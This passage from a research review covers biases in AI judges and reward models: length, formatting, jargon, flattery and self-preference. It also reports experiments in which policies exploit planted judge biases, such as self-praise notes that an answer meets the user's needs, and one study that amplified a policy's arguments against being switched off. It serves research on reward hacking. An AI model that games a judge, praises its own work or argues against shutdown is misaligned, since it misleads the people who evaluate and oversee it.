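| Summaries: AI-trained against starting policy | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human-trained against starting policy | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI-trained against human-trained | 50% | 47% |
| Dialogue: AI-trained against starting policy | 63% | 61% |
| Dialogue: human-trained against starting policy | 64% | 61% |
| Dialogue: AI-trained against human-trained | 52% | 50% |

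For summaries, correcting for length shrinks the AI-trained policy's lead over the starting policy, measured as its win rate above 50%, from 21 points to 9, so length accounts for more than half of the lead. The human-trained policy's lead shrinks by the same amount. In helpful dialogue, the correction makes little difference. On a fourth dataset, the Stanford Human Preferences collection, Lee and colleagues found no meaningful improvement over the baseline from either kind of label after correcting for length. They caution that the correction depends on the regression having captured the relationship between length and preference.

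Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied the same idea to an AI evaluator. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, and it is the source of the win rates against GPT-4 Turbo above. An instruction to be concise or detailed was enough to move one GPT-4 model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%. To remove the effect, they modelled the evaluator's preference for model m over baseline b on prompt x as

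P(m preferred) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

The first term represents the general difference between the models. In the second, ΔL is the difference in length and s its standard deviation, and the tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. The third term accounts for the prompt's difficulty. After fitting the formula to the evaluator's verdicts, they set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. The same GPT-4 model's win rate then varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The ranking of models also came closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers, and the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

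Models that gave short answers rose in the corrected ranking, including one version of GPT-4 that moved up 20 places. The models that fell the most were open-source ones trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with these models having exploited the evaluator's bias.

The win rates of Yuan and colleagues predate this correction. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) attributes the growth in answer length under their method to the judge's length bias. It repeats the method on a smaller model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, with a different rule for choosing pairs. The preferred answer is the shortest of those with nearly the same top score, and the rejected answer is the longest of the lowest-scoring ones. Over four rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 25.5% to 35.5%, while average length grew by only 3%. A model can therefore improve from its own judgments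 without writing much longer answers. This result does not show how much of the original gain came from length, because the model and the training rounds were different and the evaluator was still GPT-4.

### The objection that people also prefer long answers

Switching from human to AI labels may add no new problem if human annotators also reward length. Lee and colleagues' results support this view. Training on human labels and training on AI labels lengthened summaries by almost the same amount, and correcting for length reduced both policies' leads equally. The size of that correction suggests that their human evaluators favoured longer summaries, so human evaluation is not a neutral check on length. Liu and colleagues still list how the judge's bias affects later training among the key questions about AI feedback.

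The comparison by Saito and colleagues suggests the opposite. Their measure uses human choices as the standard, so a preference for length that people share does not raise the score, except through mislabelled pairs. GPT-4 still scored 0.328. The task may partly explain why the two studies differ. Saito and colleagues measured bias on general conversations, where answers can run longer more freely than summaries can. Earlier work they cite found that GPT-4 preferred shorter summaries when it scored them one at a time.

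More recent tests suggest that AI judges favour longer answers even more than people do. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which evaluates spoken dialogue, reports a length bias of 17.3% for AI judges and 12.9% for human ones. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested AI judges only on pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as ties. Every AI judge chose the longer answer more often, although a judge that shared people's preferences would have favoured neither.

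Even if AI judges and people were equally biased, their biases could have different effects in training. AlpacaEval's creators at first didn't control for length because people showed similar biases in their data. Dubois and colleagues report that once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, AI systems could exploit the AI judge's biases in ways that human biases would probably not have allowed. This is their assessment, since they didn't repeat their concise and detailed prompts with human evaluators. AI labels are also cheap enough to collect again after every round of training. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the judge labelled answers that earlier rounds had already made longer.

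### Useful length and padding

None of these corrections distinguishes an answer that is longer because it explains more from one that is longer because it repeats itself. Setting the length term to zero removes the credit for both. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of content by editing answers in two ways. The first expands an answer, mostly with filler, so a judge that prefers the expanded version is rewarding length. The second cuts an answer short, and a judge that prefers the complete version may be rewarding either length or content. A judge that rewards only content should prefer the complete answer to the shortened one but show no preference for the answer expanded with filler.

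Claude came closest to this pattern. It had a slight bias against the filler (−0.12) and preferred the complete answer 96% of the time. All five judges could recognise a complete answer when the longer answer was also the better one.

Similar reasoning may explain why judges that penalise padding still give higher scores to long answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of AI judges in medicine, an answer twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher on one set of questions. In multi-turn conversations, the difference reached 3 places. Both figures compare answers to the same question under the same judge and adjust for which model wrote them. But nobody added filler to these answers, and a longer medical answer may well cover more of what the patient needs to know. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), where AI judges and people scored answers to questions about code, length explained only about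 3% of the variation in the gap between AI and human scores.

Extra content can also be informative but wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) finds that AI judges of answers about images favour the more informative answer even when the image contradicts it. On one benchmark, the more informative answer was the worse one in 32% of pairs, and judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the experimenters raised the share of such pairs to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A policy trained against such a judge could raise its score by adding specific claims without checking them.

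### Length growth in recent training experiments

Training with rubrics can also reward length, because a rubric item that asks whether an answer mentions something is easier to satisfy with a longer answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), average answer length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters in one experiment, and from 2,067 to 3,444 on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Across 500 prompts and eight checkpoints, longer answers satisfied more of the items that require something to be present. Length made essentially no difference for items that require something to be absent, such as an error. Longer answers also contain more claims, each of which could be false, which fits the study's findings on factual accuracy. The evidence is correlational, and the study does not claim that the rubric design caused answers to grow.

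*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained policies on legal and financial questions with many different judges. With every judge, average answers grew from about 1,900 tokens in law and 2,400 in finance to about 4,900, so a peculiarity of one judge is unlikely to explain the growth. The training had no effective KL penalty, and the results do not show whether the extra text was useful elaboration or padding. In another run in the same study, answers shrank from 808 tokens to about one token within 40 steps. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), removing a length penalty made answers grow without limit, and correctness did not rise to match.

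The training method can also lengthen answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) distinguishes growth caused by the reward from growth caused by the loss function, as in GRPO. The original GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, so a long bad answer receives a weaker penalty per token than a short bad answer. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, cites a finding that GRPO lengthens incorrect answers in particular, even when the reward comes from an automatic check of the result. An experimenter who sees answers grow under an AI judge therefore needs a comparison run with the same loss and a different reward before blaming the judge.

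*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) makes such a comparison, but with a reward model instead of direct verdicts from an AI judge. Before training, the policy's answers to a set of general instructions averaged 668 tokens. Training with a verifier, which rewards correct answers, shortened them to about 440. Training with the reward model shortened them to 400 tokens on mathematical prompts and lengthened them to 729 on chat prompts. On a mathematics test, answers stayed close to their original length in every run. So the reward model lengthened answers only when the policy was trained on chat prompts and tested on open-ended questions, where it is hardest to tell a longer answer from a better one.

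## Formatting, jargon and flattery in reward models

Length is the easiest distractor feature to measure, but a reward model can also learn from preference pairs to favor bold text, lists, technical vocabulary and flattery. A policy trained with that reward model can then learn to produce them.

### Reward models and people on the same edited answers

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters on five features: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with and flattering the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For a question about the benefits of exercise, the paper's sample answer with jargon begins "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis through systolic/diastolic regulation". The vague answer reads "Exercise helps with weight,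 improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being."

To build the test pairs, GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The reward models compared only the two rewrites, so side effects of rewriting, such as smoother grammar, should be present in both. Each feature had 100 questions. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions contained an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the vagueness questions concerned language-processing research, where a vague answer is clearly a fault. The edits did not always isolate the feature. The sample answer for length also adds specifics, such as jogging for 30 minutes a day, so some of the preference for longer versions may be a preference for content.

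Three crowdworkers judged each of the same pairs and the majority decided, except for vagueness, where three of the researchers judged the pairs.

The reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. People chose the structured version about as often, and the reward models disagreed with them on only 12.6% of those pairs. But people chose the longer version in just 33.7% of pairs, so the reward models' preference for length, though milder, was much further from human judgment. The reward models had no overall preference on jargon, choosing it in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%. The reward models disagreed with people on more than 50% of pairs for both jargon and vagueness. Two judges independently choosing jargon at those two rates would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models' choices on jargon were almost no guide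 to what people wanted.

Sycophancy was mainly a problem for AI judges. The four reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did. But GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared the answers directly, chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. Preference labels from these judges would therefore reward flattery more than human labels would. All three are older models, and Lukassen and colleagues did not test the newer judges for flattery.

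### The link to the training data

All four reward models had learned from the same collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, released by the developer Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe its labels as human choices, but that can be true of only part of the collection, which includes a data set called OffsetBias. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses OffsetBias, and explains that GPT-4 wrote its worse answers with deliberate faults. The labels in OffsetBias therefore come from how the pairs were made, not from people choosing between answers.

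In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer used a list, it was labelled as preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues then measured the correlation between each feature and being chosen in the edited pairs. Averaged over the five features, it was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can turn slight imbalances in their training data into strong preferences.

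The evidence that reward models amplify imbalances in their training data is stronger for structure than for jargon. Labels in the training data favoured jargon 54.4% of the time, but the reward models chose it in only 47.5% of the edited pairs, so they did not amplify that imbalance. Ordinary training pairs differ in many ways at once, so the labels may have favoured answers with lists because those answers were better in other ways. A direct test would be to change the imbalance and retrain the reward model.

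### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

As a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the training data through counterfactual data augmentation, which adds pairs that contradict the suspected bias. They looked for Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon. They then had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer and kept the original label, so the answer with the feature lost to the one without it. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature, added some ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs for structure and jargon, and fine-tuned the reward models on the result.

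The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in preference for the version with the feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
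| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often the reward models and people chose a feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Agreement clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. The reward models had not favoured structure or sycophancy more than people did, so reducing their preference for these features could only overcorrect. A combined run with 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness lowered the preference for length from 60.1% to 45.2% and for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human rate.

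These new pairs have the same weakness as the extra answers that Zhou and colleagues used to retrain a judge. The feature appears only on worse answers, so a reward model can learn that lists are bad in general. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed, but that test probably wouldn't reveal the problem because few of its pairs have a list in only one answer. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at about 12% or less in every category. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy against the corrected reward models.

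### Planting bold text and lists in the training data

Zhang and colleagues first checked existing data sets for bold text. In Chatbot Arena, which people label, 7.6% of preferred answers and 4.5% of rejected ones contained it. In AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 labels, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. UltraFeedback, also labelled by GPT-4, had only a small gap, 3.2% against 2.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that formatting had less influence there because GPT-4 scored answers separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following.

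The large gap in AlpacaEval could exist without a bias, since its answers come from 258 models and the better models may use more bold text. But when answers were edited so that a pair differed only in bold text, GPT-4 Turbo still favoured the bold one 89.5% of the time, with ties counting as half.

They then introduced the bias themselves. They started from 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs with clear differences in GPT-4's scores and removed every pair containing the format under study. They then added a small number of pairs whose answers differed only in format, and always labelled the answer with bold text or lists as the better one. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on each mixture and tested it on 200 edited pairs per format.

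Without planted pairs, the reward model chose bold text 57.5% of the time and lists 51.0%. When planted pairs made up 0.14% of the data (at most about 100 pairs), it chose bold text 61.0% of the time and lists 71.5%. At 0.7% (at most about 500 pairs), the rates were 88.0% and 77.5%. Doubling the share of list pairs to 1.4% raised the rate for lists by only two more percentage points.

The design helps explain why so few pairs were enough. Only the format could account for the label in a planted pair, whereas an ordinary pair has many differences that could, and the reward model spreads the credit among them. The experimenters had also removed the ordinary pairs in which answers with bold text might have lost. The same number of biased pairs would probably have less effect in a natural data set, where formatted answers sometimes lose.

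Deleting formatted answers was also a poor remedy. Removing every pair with bold text or lists discarded 57% of the original data and made the reward model less accurate. A correction that separated the score for format from the score for quality did better.

### What selection and training did with the biased reward models

A policy can exploit a reward model even without further training. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues sampled up to 256 answers per prompt from Llama 3 8B. With a reward model trained on both kinds of planted pairs, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model trained without planted pairs, though typically less.

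The training experiments used a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely wrote bold text, and a reward model whose data contained 0.7% planted bold pairs and 1.4% planted list pairs. In offline DPO, the starting policy answered all 60,000 prompts, the reward model ranked the answers once, and the policy was trained on the best and worst answers to each prompt. Online iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds, and the newly trained policy wrote the answers for the next round. In the PPO run, the reward model also scored fresh answers during training.

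| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Online iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

Online training raised the use of bold text far more than offline training with the same number of prompts. A policy that initially uses bold text in 0.4% of its answers gives offline DPO few bold examples to reward. In the online runs, each round made bold answers more common, so the next round had more of them to reward.

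The table doesn't show how much of the growth came from the planted pairs. In an earlier run, other researchers trained the same starting model with online iterative DPO, using a reward model trained on a larger set of ordinary preference data, and the resulting model used bold text in 41.5% of answers. So an unplanted bias, or a real link between bold text and quality in that data, can have as large an effect.

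This is not a clear case of reward hacking either. Win rates rose along with the formatting, and mathematics scores rose in the DPO runs but fell by three points with PPO. However, the win rates come from GPT-4, which also favours bold text, and the correction for length does not remove that bias. The mathematics scores are more independent, but they give little evidence of whether the added formatting made ordinary answers easier or harder to read.

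### A feature that accompanies better answers

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the labels favored formatting for its own sake. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that a feature can spread even when the judge disfavors it, if the better candidate answers tend to have it.

Researchers deliberately fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, to give two kinds of answer when a prompt contained the words "can you". Some answers were accurate, safe and used the word "AI" often. The others were unhelpful or harmful and seldom used it. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF data set. GPT-4.1 ranked each set of four, and the best and worst answers became a preference pair. When GPT-4.1 compared two answers with otherwise similar content, it chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time.

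Hahm and colleagues also trained two other policies. Answers containing "AI" were only slightly better than those without it for one policy, and about the same quality for the other. The table shows how often the word appeared on each side of the resulting pairs, and how often it appeared in the selected answer as the number of candidates in best-of-n sampling rose from 1 to 16.

| Link between "AI" and quality | Only in the preferred answer | Only in the rejected answer | In both | In neither | Selected answers with "AI" |
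|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 41.2% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 55.6% | 20% to 60% |
| Weak | 22.6% | 0.7% | 2.4% | 74.3% | 11% to 33% |
| Negligible | 5.7% | 9.2% | 2.7% | 82.4% | No increase |

A reward model learns little about the word from pairs where both answers or neither contain it. It learns mainly from the pairs in the first two columns, where only one answer does. If the word were the only feature available to a reward model, the Bradley-Terry formula would assign it the logarithm of the ratio between those columns, which is about 5.8 points in the strong case, 3.5 in the weak case and −0.5 in the negligible case. A real reward model can also use the difference in quality, and it attributes most of the preference to that. In the strong case, the reward model scored answers with "AI" an average of 0.6 points higher than similar answers without it, and scored them higher in 76.9% of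 comparisons.

Human labels produced the same imbalance, so replacing the AI judge with people would not have solved the problem. When 20 crowdworkers picked the best and worst answers to about 1,000 prompts, the word appeared only in the best answer in 36.1% of cases and only in the worst in 1.3%.

With the strong link, PPO and DPO raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%. Hahm and colleagues tested the weak and negligible links only with best-of-n sampling, so the effect of full training in those cases is unknown.

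Further experiments separate two mechanisms. In one, the reward model learns to favour the word "AI". Hahm and colleagues used the biased preference data to train reward models for two ordinary policies, in which the word had no link to quality. The word's share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one policy and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other, much less than in the engineered policy.

The other mechanism can occur without any bias in the reward model. Four independent reward models all preferred answers without "AI" when the content was similar, but best-of-n sampling with any of them still selected answers containing the word more often as n grew. This follows from the formula for the optimal policy. Suppose half of a policy's answers are good and contain the word, and the other half are poor and don't. A judge scores the good answers 1 and the poor ones 0, with no bonus for the word, and β is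 1. The good answers then have a weight of 0.5 · e¹ = 1.36 and the poor ones 0.5 · e⁰ = 0.5, so training raises the share of answers with the word from 50% to 73%.

Quality rose along with use of the word "AI" in these runs, at least as judged by GPT-4.1, which had also labelled the training pairs. The runs therefore don't meet the definition of reward hacking. Whether the outcome is harmful depends on the feature. Repeating "AI" is a nuisance, but Hahm and colleagues also increased nine other features using best-of-n sampling, including promotion of Tesla or Coca-Cola, claims that women are superior to men, and a policy's arguments against being switched off.

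A smaller experiment mixed pairs of this kind into HH-RLHF's own human-labeled pairs, and the effect appeared when the added pairs made up 5% of the data. Zhang and colleagues needed a smaller share, which makes sense because Hahm and colleagues' pairs also differ in quality, so the reward model can learn to predict the label from quality instead.

The remedies reduced the use of the word "AI" mainly by giving up quality. Two reward models designed to resist irrelevant features held the share of answers containing the word to 59% and 67% during PPO, but the policies beat the starting model only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third, the share reached 100% and the win rate passed 90%. Collecting new pairs from the trained policy and retraining the reward model also helped after several rounds. By then nearly all of the policy's new answers contained "AI", so the word appeared on both sides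 of the new pairs and no longer affected the labels. In the fifth round the word spread far more slowly, but quality also improved more slowly.

In the strong case, the answers without "AI" came from instructions to be unhelpful and harmful, a much sharper contrast than an ordinary policy would produce. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such a link arises in normal training. It might, for example, arise in a pool of answers from strong and weak models, because the stronger models' stylistic habits would accompany their better answers.

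### Self-preference when the answers come from different models

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, can also bias the labels. It should matter little when both answers in a pair come from the same policy, even if that policy is also the judge, because any bonus applies to both answers and cancels out. But many public data sets compare answers from different models. UltraFeedback, for example, takes its four answers to each prompt from four different models, and GPT-4 labels them. If a data set includes the judge's own answers alongside those of other models, only the judge's answers get the bonus.

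Liu, Li and colleagues tested whether such a preference passes from one model to another. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B as a judge on verdicts and written explanations from a larger teacher model. One training set, AutoJ-pairwise, had about 3,400 comparisons labelled by GPT-4, many of them involving GPT-4's own answers. To see what GPT-4 contributed as a teacher, they trained a second judge on the same comparisons, labelled by GPT-3.5 Turbo instead.

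They then tested both judges on pairs of answers from MT-Bench, one by GPT-4 and one by another model. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 62.8% of these pairs, the judge taught by GPT-4 in 75.3%, and the judge taught by GPT-3.5 Turbo in 66.5%. GPT-4 often wrote the better answer, so only a judge's excess over the human figure suggests a bias, and even that may be overstated, because any ties count against GPT-4 in the human figure. The gap of about 9 points between the two judges is better evidence, since they differ only in their teacher.

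On OffsetBias, for which GPT-4 wrote deliberately worse answers, the judge taught by GPT-4 was right 18.2% of the time and the one taught by GPT-3.5 Turbo 26.9%. Mistral 7B without this training scored only 32.2%, so much of the difficulty comes from how deceptive the answers are. When Liu, Li and colleagues kept only the training examples on which both teachers agreed on the verdict, the gap between the two judges shrank from 8.7 to 5.0 points. The remaining gap must come largely from the teachers' explanations. A reward model or DPO run that learns only from the verdicts would not pick up that part of the bias.

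Their remedy adds a second model that helps filter out doubtful labels and rewrites the explanations to focus on serious flaws. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the second model, the judge's preference for GPT-4's answers fell from 75.3% to 68.7%, and its agreement with human labels on MT-Bench as a whole rose from 70.0% to 71.5%. They trained no policy against any of these judges, so the effect on a policy is untested.

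Self-preference is not universal. *Judging the Judges* compared answers by Gemini and Claude on 50 prompts and found that judges did not always prefer their own family. A judge may also favour a style rather than an author. In the examples that Liu, Li and colleagues examined, GPT-4's explanations gave credit for extensive citations, rich information and depth of reasoning, which are typical of its own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) likewise treats style as one of two factors to adjust when reducing self-preference, along with post-training data. If judges do favour a style, the argument about a single policy fails, because the policy's answers to one prompt can differ in how closely they match that style. The bonus then no longer cancels, and training would favour the answers most like the judge's own.

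## Planted biases in rubric-based training

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a judge scores each new answer during training, so its biases enter the reward directly, whereas a reward model acquires its biases before the policy's training begins. Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a rubric-based judge to see when a policy exploits them and how much its quality drops.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

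Each prompt has its own rubric of weighted criteria. One medical criterion, from *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), is "States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy". A language model often writes the rubric too. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the model receives a question and a reference answer and sorts its criteria into four groups: essential facts and safety checks, important reasoning, optional extras such as style, and common pitfalls.

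The judge then decides whether each criterion holds for an answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual formula for turning these decisions into a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = (weight of desirable properties present + weight of undesirable properties absent) / total weight

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for the right diagnosis, 3 for advice on when to see a doctor, and 2 for avoiding a dangerous combination of drugs. An answer that gets the diagnosis right and avoids the dangerous combination, but doesn't say when to see a doctor, earns (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. GRPO compares this reward with the rewards for other answers to the same prompt.

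A rubric is more specific than a request for one overall score, but a judge can still apply it wrongly. The judge must decide whether a vague sentence counts as advice, and it may mark a criterion as met merely because the answer claims to meet it.

An ordinary training run doesn't show how much such errors matter. Suppose the judge's average score rises while the answers grow longer, gain headings and begin closing with an assurance that they meet the request. Better content could explain the rise, but so could a bias toward length, headings or such assurances, or a mixture of these. The developer used a judge because true quality is hard to measure, so they can't easily tell which explanation is right. Without knowing when any exploitation began, they also can't test whether a warning method would have caught it in time.

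### A judge with a known bias

Wang and colleagues' training environment, CHERRL, avoids these problems by adding a single bias of known size:

training reward = clean judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The clean judge scores the answer against the rubric, from 0 to 1. A second judge checks only for the planted feature and gives a bonus of 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. Both judges are Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy is Qwen3-4B, which is trained with GRPO. The experimenters record the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they always know how much of the reward comes from the feature.

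They trained on two sets of prompts, the medical questions of HealthBench and the instruction-following tasks of VerInstruct, with four kinds of feature:

- Lexical: words related to "empower" on VerInstruct, and closing phrases with "feel free" on HealthBench.
- Tone: polite or reassuring closing remarks, including blessings.
- Self-praise: a note at the end claiming that the answer meets the user's needs.
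- Format: a rigid layout, such as exactly three headed sections.

In six of the eight combinations, the training reward kept climbing while the clean judge's score levelled off or fell. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench.

The clean judge's score is not an independent measure of quality, because the judge is also a language model with its own biases and the policy trains on its score. As a check, two of the researchers scored answers from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps themselves, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average. Benchmarks that were not used in the reward give stronger evidence of harm.

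### What the exploitation cost

The main benchmark was IFBench for the VerInstruct runs and HealthBench itself for the HealthBench runs. IFBench uses instructions that a program can check. Arena-Hard and WritingBench are more general tests, and a language model scores the answers on Arena-Hard.

| Prompts | Planted feature | IFBench or HealthBench | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
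| VerInstruct | Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| VerInstruct | None | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| HealthBench | Before training | 42.8 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| HealthBench | None | 47.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
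| HealthBench | Tone | 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |

Self-praise did the most damage, leaving the policy 11.3 points below clean training on HealthBench and 9.6 points below it on IFBench. Both scores were well below the untrained model's. The other two features on VerInstruct also left the policy below the untrained model.

On HealthBench, the lexical and tone biases had milder effects. Clean training gained 4.6 points, and the biases reduced that gain by 3.0 and 4.2 points respectively, so both policies still finished slightly above the untrained model. As in the worked example with a bonus of 2 for decoration, the loss is visible only in comparison with a clean run, which a developer who doesn't know what the bias is cannot carry out.

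On Arena-Hard, the policy trained on VerInstruct with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, above both the untrained model and the clean run, although its IFBench score fell by 8 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the exploited features also mislead the model that scores Arena-Hard. That is possible, but self-praise in the HealthBench run and clean training on VerInstruct both lowered the Arena-Hard score. The runs may instead have damaged skills that Arena-Hard hardly tests. Human scores for the same answers could help separate the two explanations. WritingBench scores fell in every run, including the clean ones, so the planted features account for only part of that decline.

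### When hacking begins

Wang and colleagues use two signals to determine when hacking begins. The first is the average gap between the training reward and the clean score. Since each bonus adds 0.5, this gap equals half the share of answers that earn the bonus. The second is the share of high-scoring answers that contain the feature. A pattern-matching program detects the feature without using the judge.

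The onset is the first step at which both signals, averaged over neighbouring steps, reach their thresholds. The experimenters try three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, at which 16%, 20% and 24% of answers earn the bonus) and four for the second signal (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). They calculate the onset for all 12 combinations and report the most common result, with the earliest and latest as a range.

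Neither signal requires the clean score to fall, so the onset marks when the feature spreads, not necessarily when harm starts. The second signal also overstates how common the feature is. An answer counts as high-scoring if its reward is at least 0.99, so an answer with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49, while an answer without it needs 0.99.

### Discoverability: which features the policy finds early

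Onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues use "discoverability" to mean how easily a policy finds a bias, and they explain it by how often the feature accompanies good answers early in training. They count an answer as successful if its clean score is above 0.5, then divide the odds that a successful answer contains the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. This odds ratio is 1 if the feature is equally common in both groups. If self-praise appeared in 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful ones, the ratio would be (0.10/0.90)/(0.17/0.83) = 0.54, close to the values they measured for self-praise.

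| Prompts and feature | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio over the first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

The three features with the lowest ratios were the last to take hold. The low ratios plausibly explain the delay, because when a feature usually appears in poor answers, their lower clean scores offset part of its bonus. But the table has only six runs, and the two latest onsets were both for self-praise, which might be slow to spread for some other reason.

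A further test with different bonus sizes weakens the explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and report that lower odds ratios still went with later onsets. But in their figures, the setting with the higher ratio had the later onset at both bonus sizes. With a bonus of 0.3, format on VerInstruct had a higher ratio than the lexical feature on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79) but a much later onset (step 316 against step 133). With a bonus of 1.0, the ratios were 0.95 and 0.87 and the onsets were steps 262 and 70. Something else must therefore affect the timing, and an obvious candidate is how often the feature appears in the starting policy's answers. The odds ratio doesn't measure this, because a rare feature can appear equally often in good and poor answers.

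Self-praise took the longest to appear but did the most damage. This fits the worked example with decorated answers, where a bonus lowered quality because decoration mostly accompanied poor answers; the odds ratio there was 0.17. The example doesn't explain the lexical bias on VerInstruct, which had a ratio slightly above 1 but still lowered the IFBench score by 6 points. A word that is harmless at its original frequency can crowd out content once the policy repeats it. Several of the detection programs that later examined this run described its answers as stuffed with "empower".

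### Exploitability: how fast the feature spreads

After hacking began, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except format on VerInstruct. On HealthBench, the share of answers with the lexical feature rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The format feature on VerInstruct took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, even after smoothing.

Wang and colleagues call the speed of this spread the bias's exploitability, and they attribute the difference in speed to how easily the policy can produce the feature. Before training Qwen3-4B, they asked it to produce each feature in 300 trials. It produced the lexical feature every time, the tone in 98.7% of trials, self-praise in 95%, and the format in only 66%. Only one run supports the link between ease and speed, because format was the only difficult feature and it spread in only one setting.

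A larger bonus made the onset earlier but hardly changed how fast the feature increased afterwards. For the lexical feature on HealthBench, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70. The format feature took between 140 and 143 steps to go from 20% to 30% at every bonus size. This may be partly because GRPO scales rewards within each group, which can give a small bonus as much effect as a large one.

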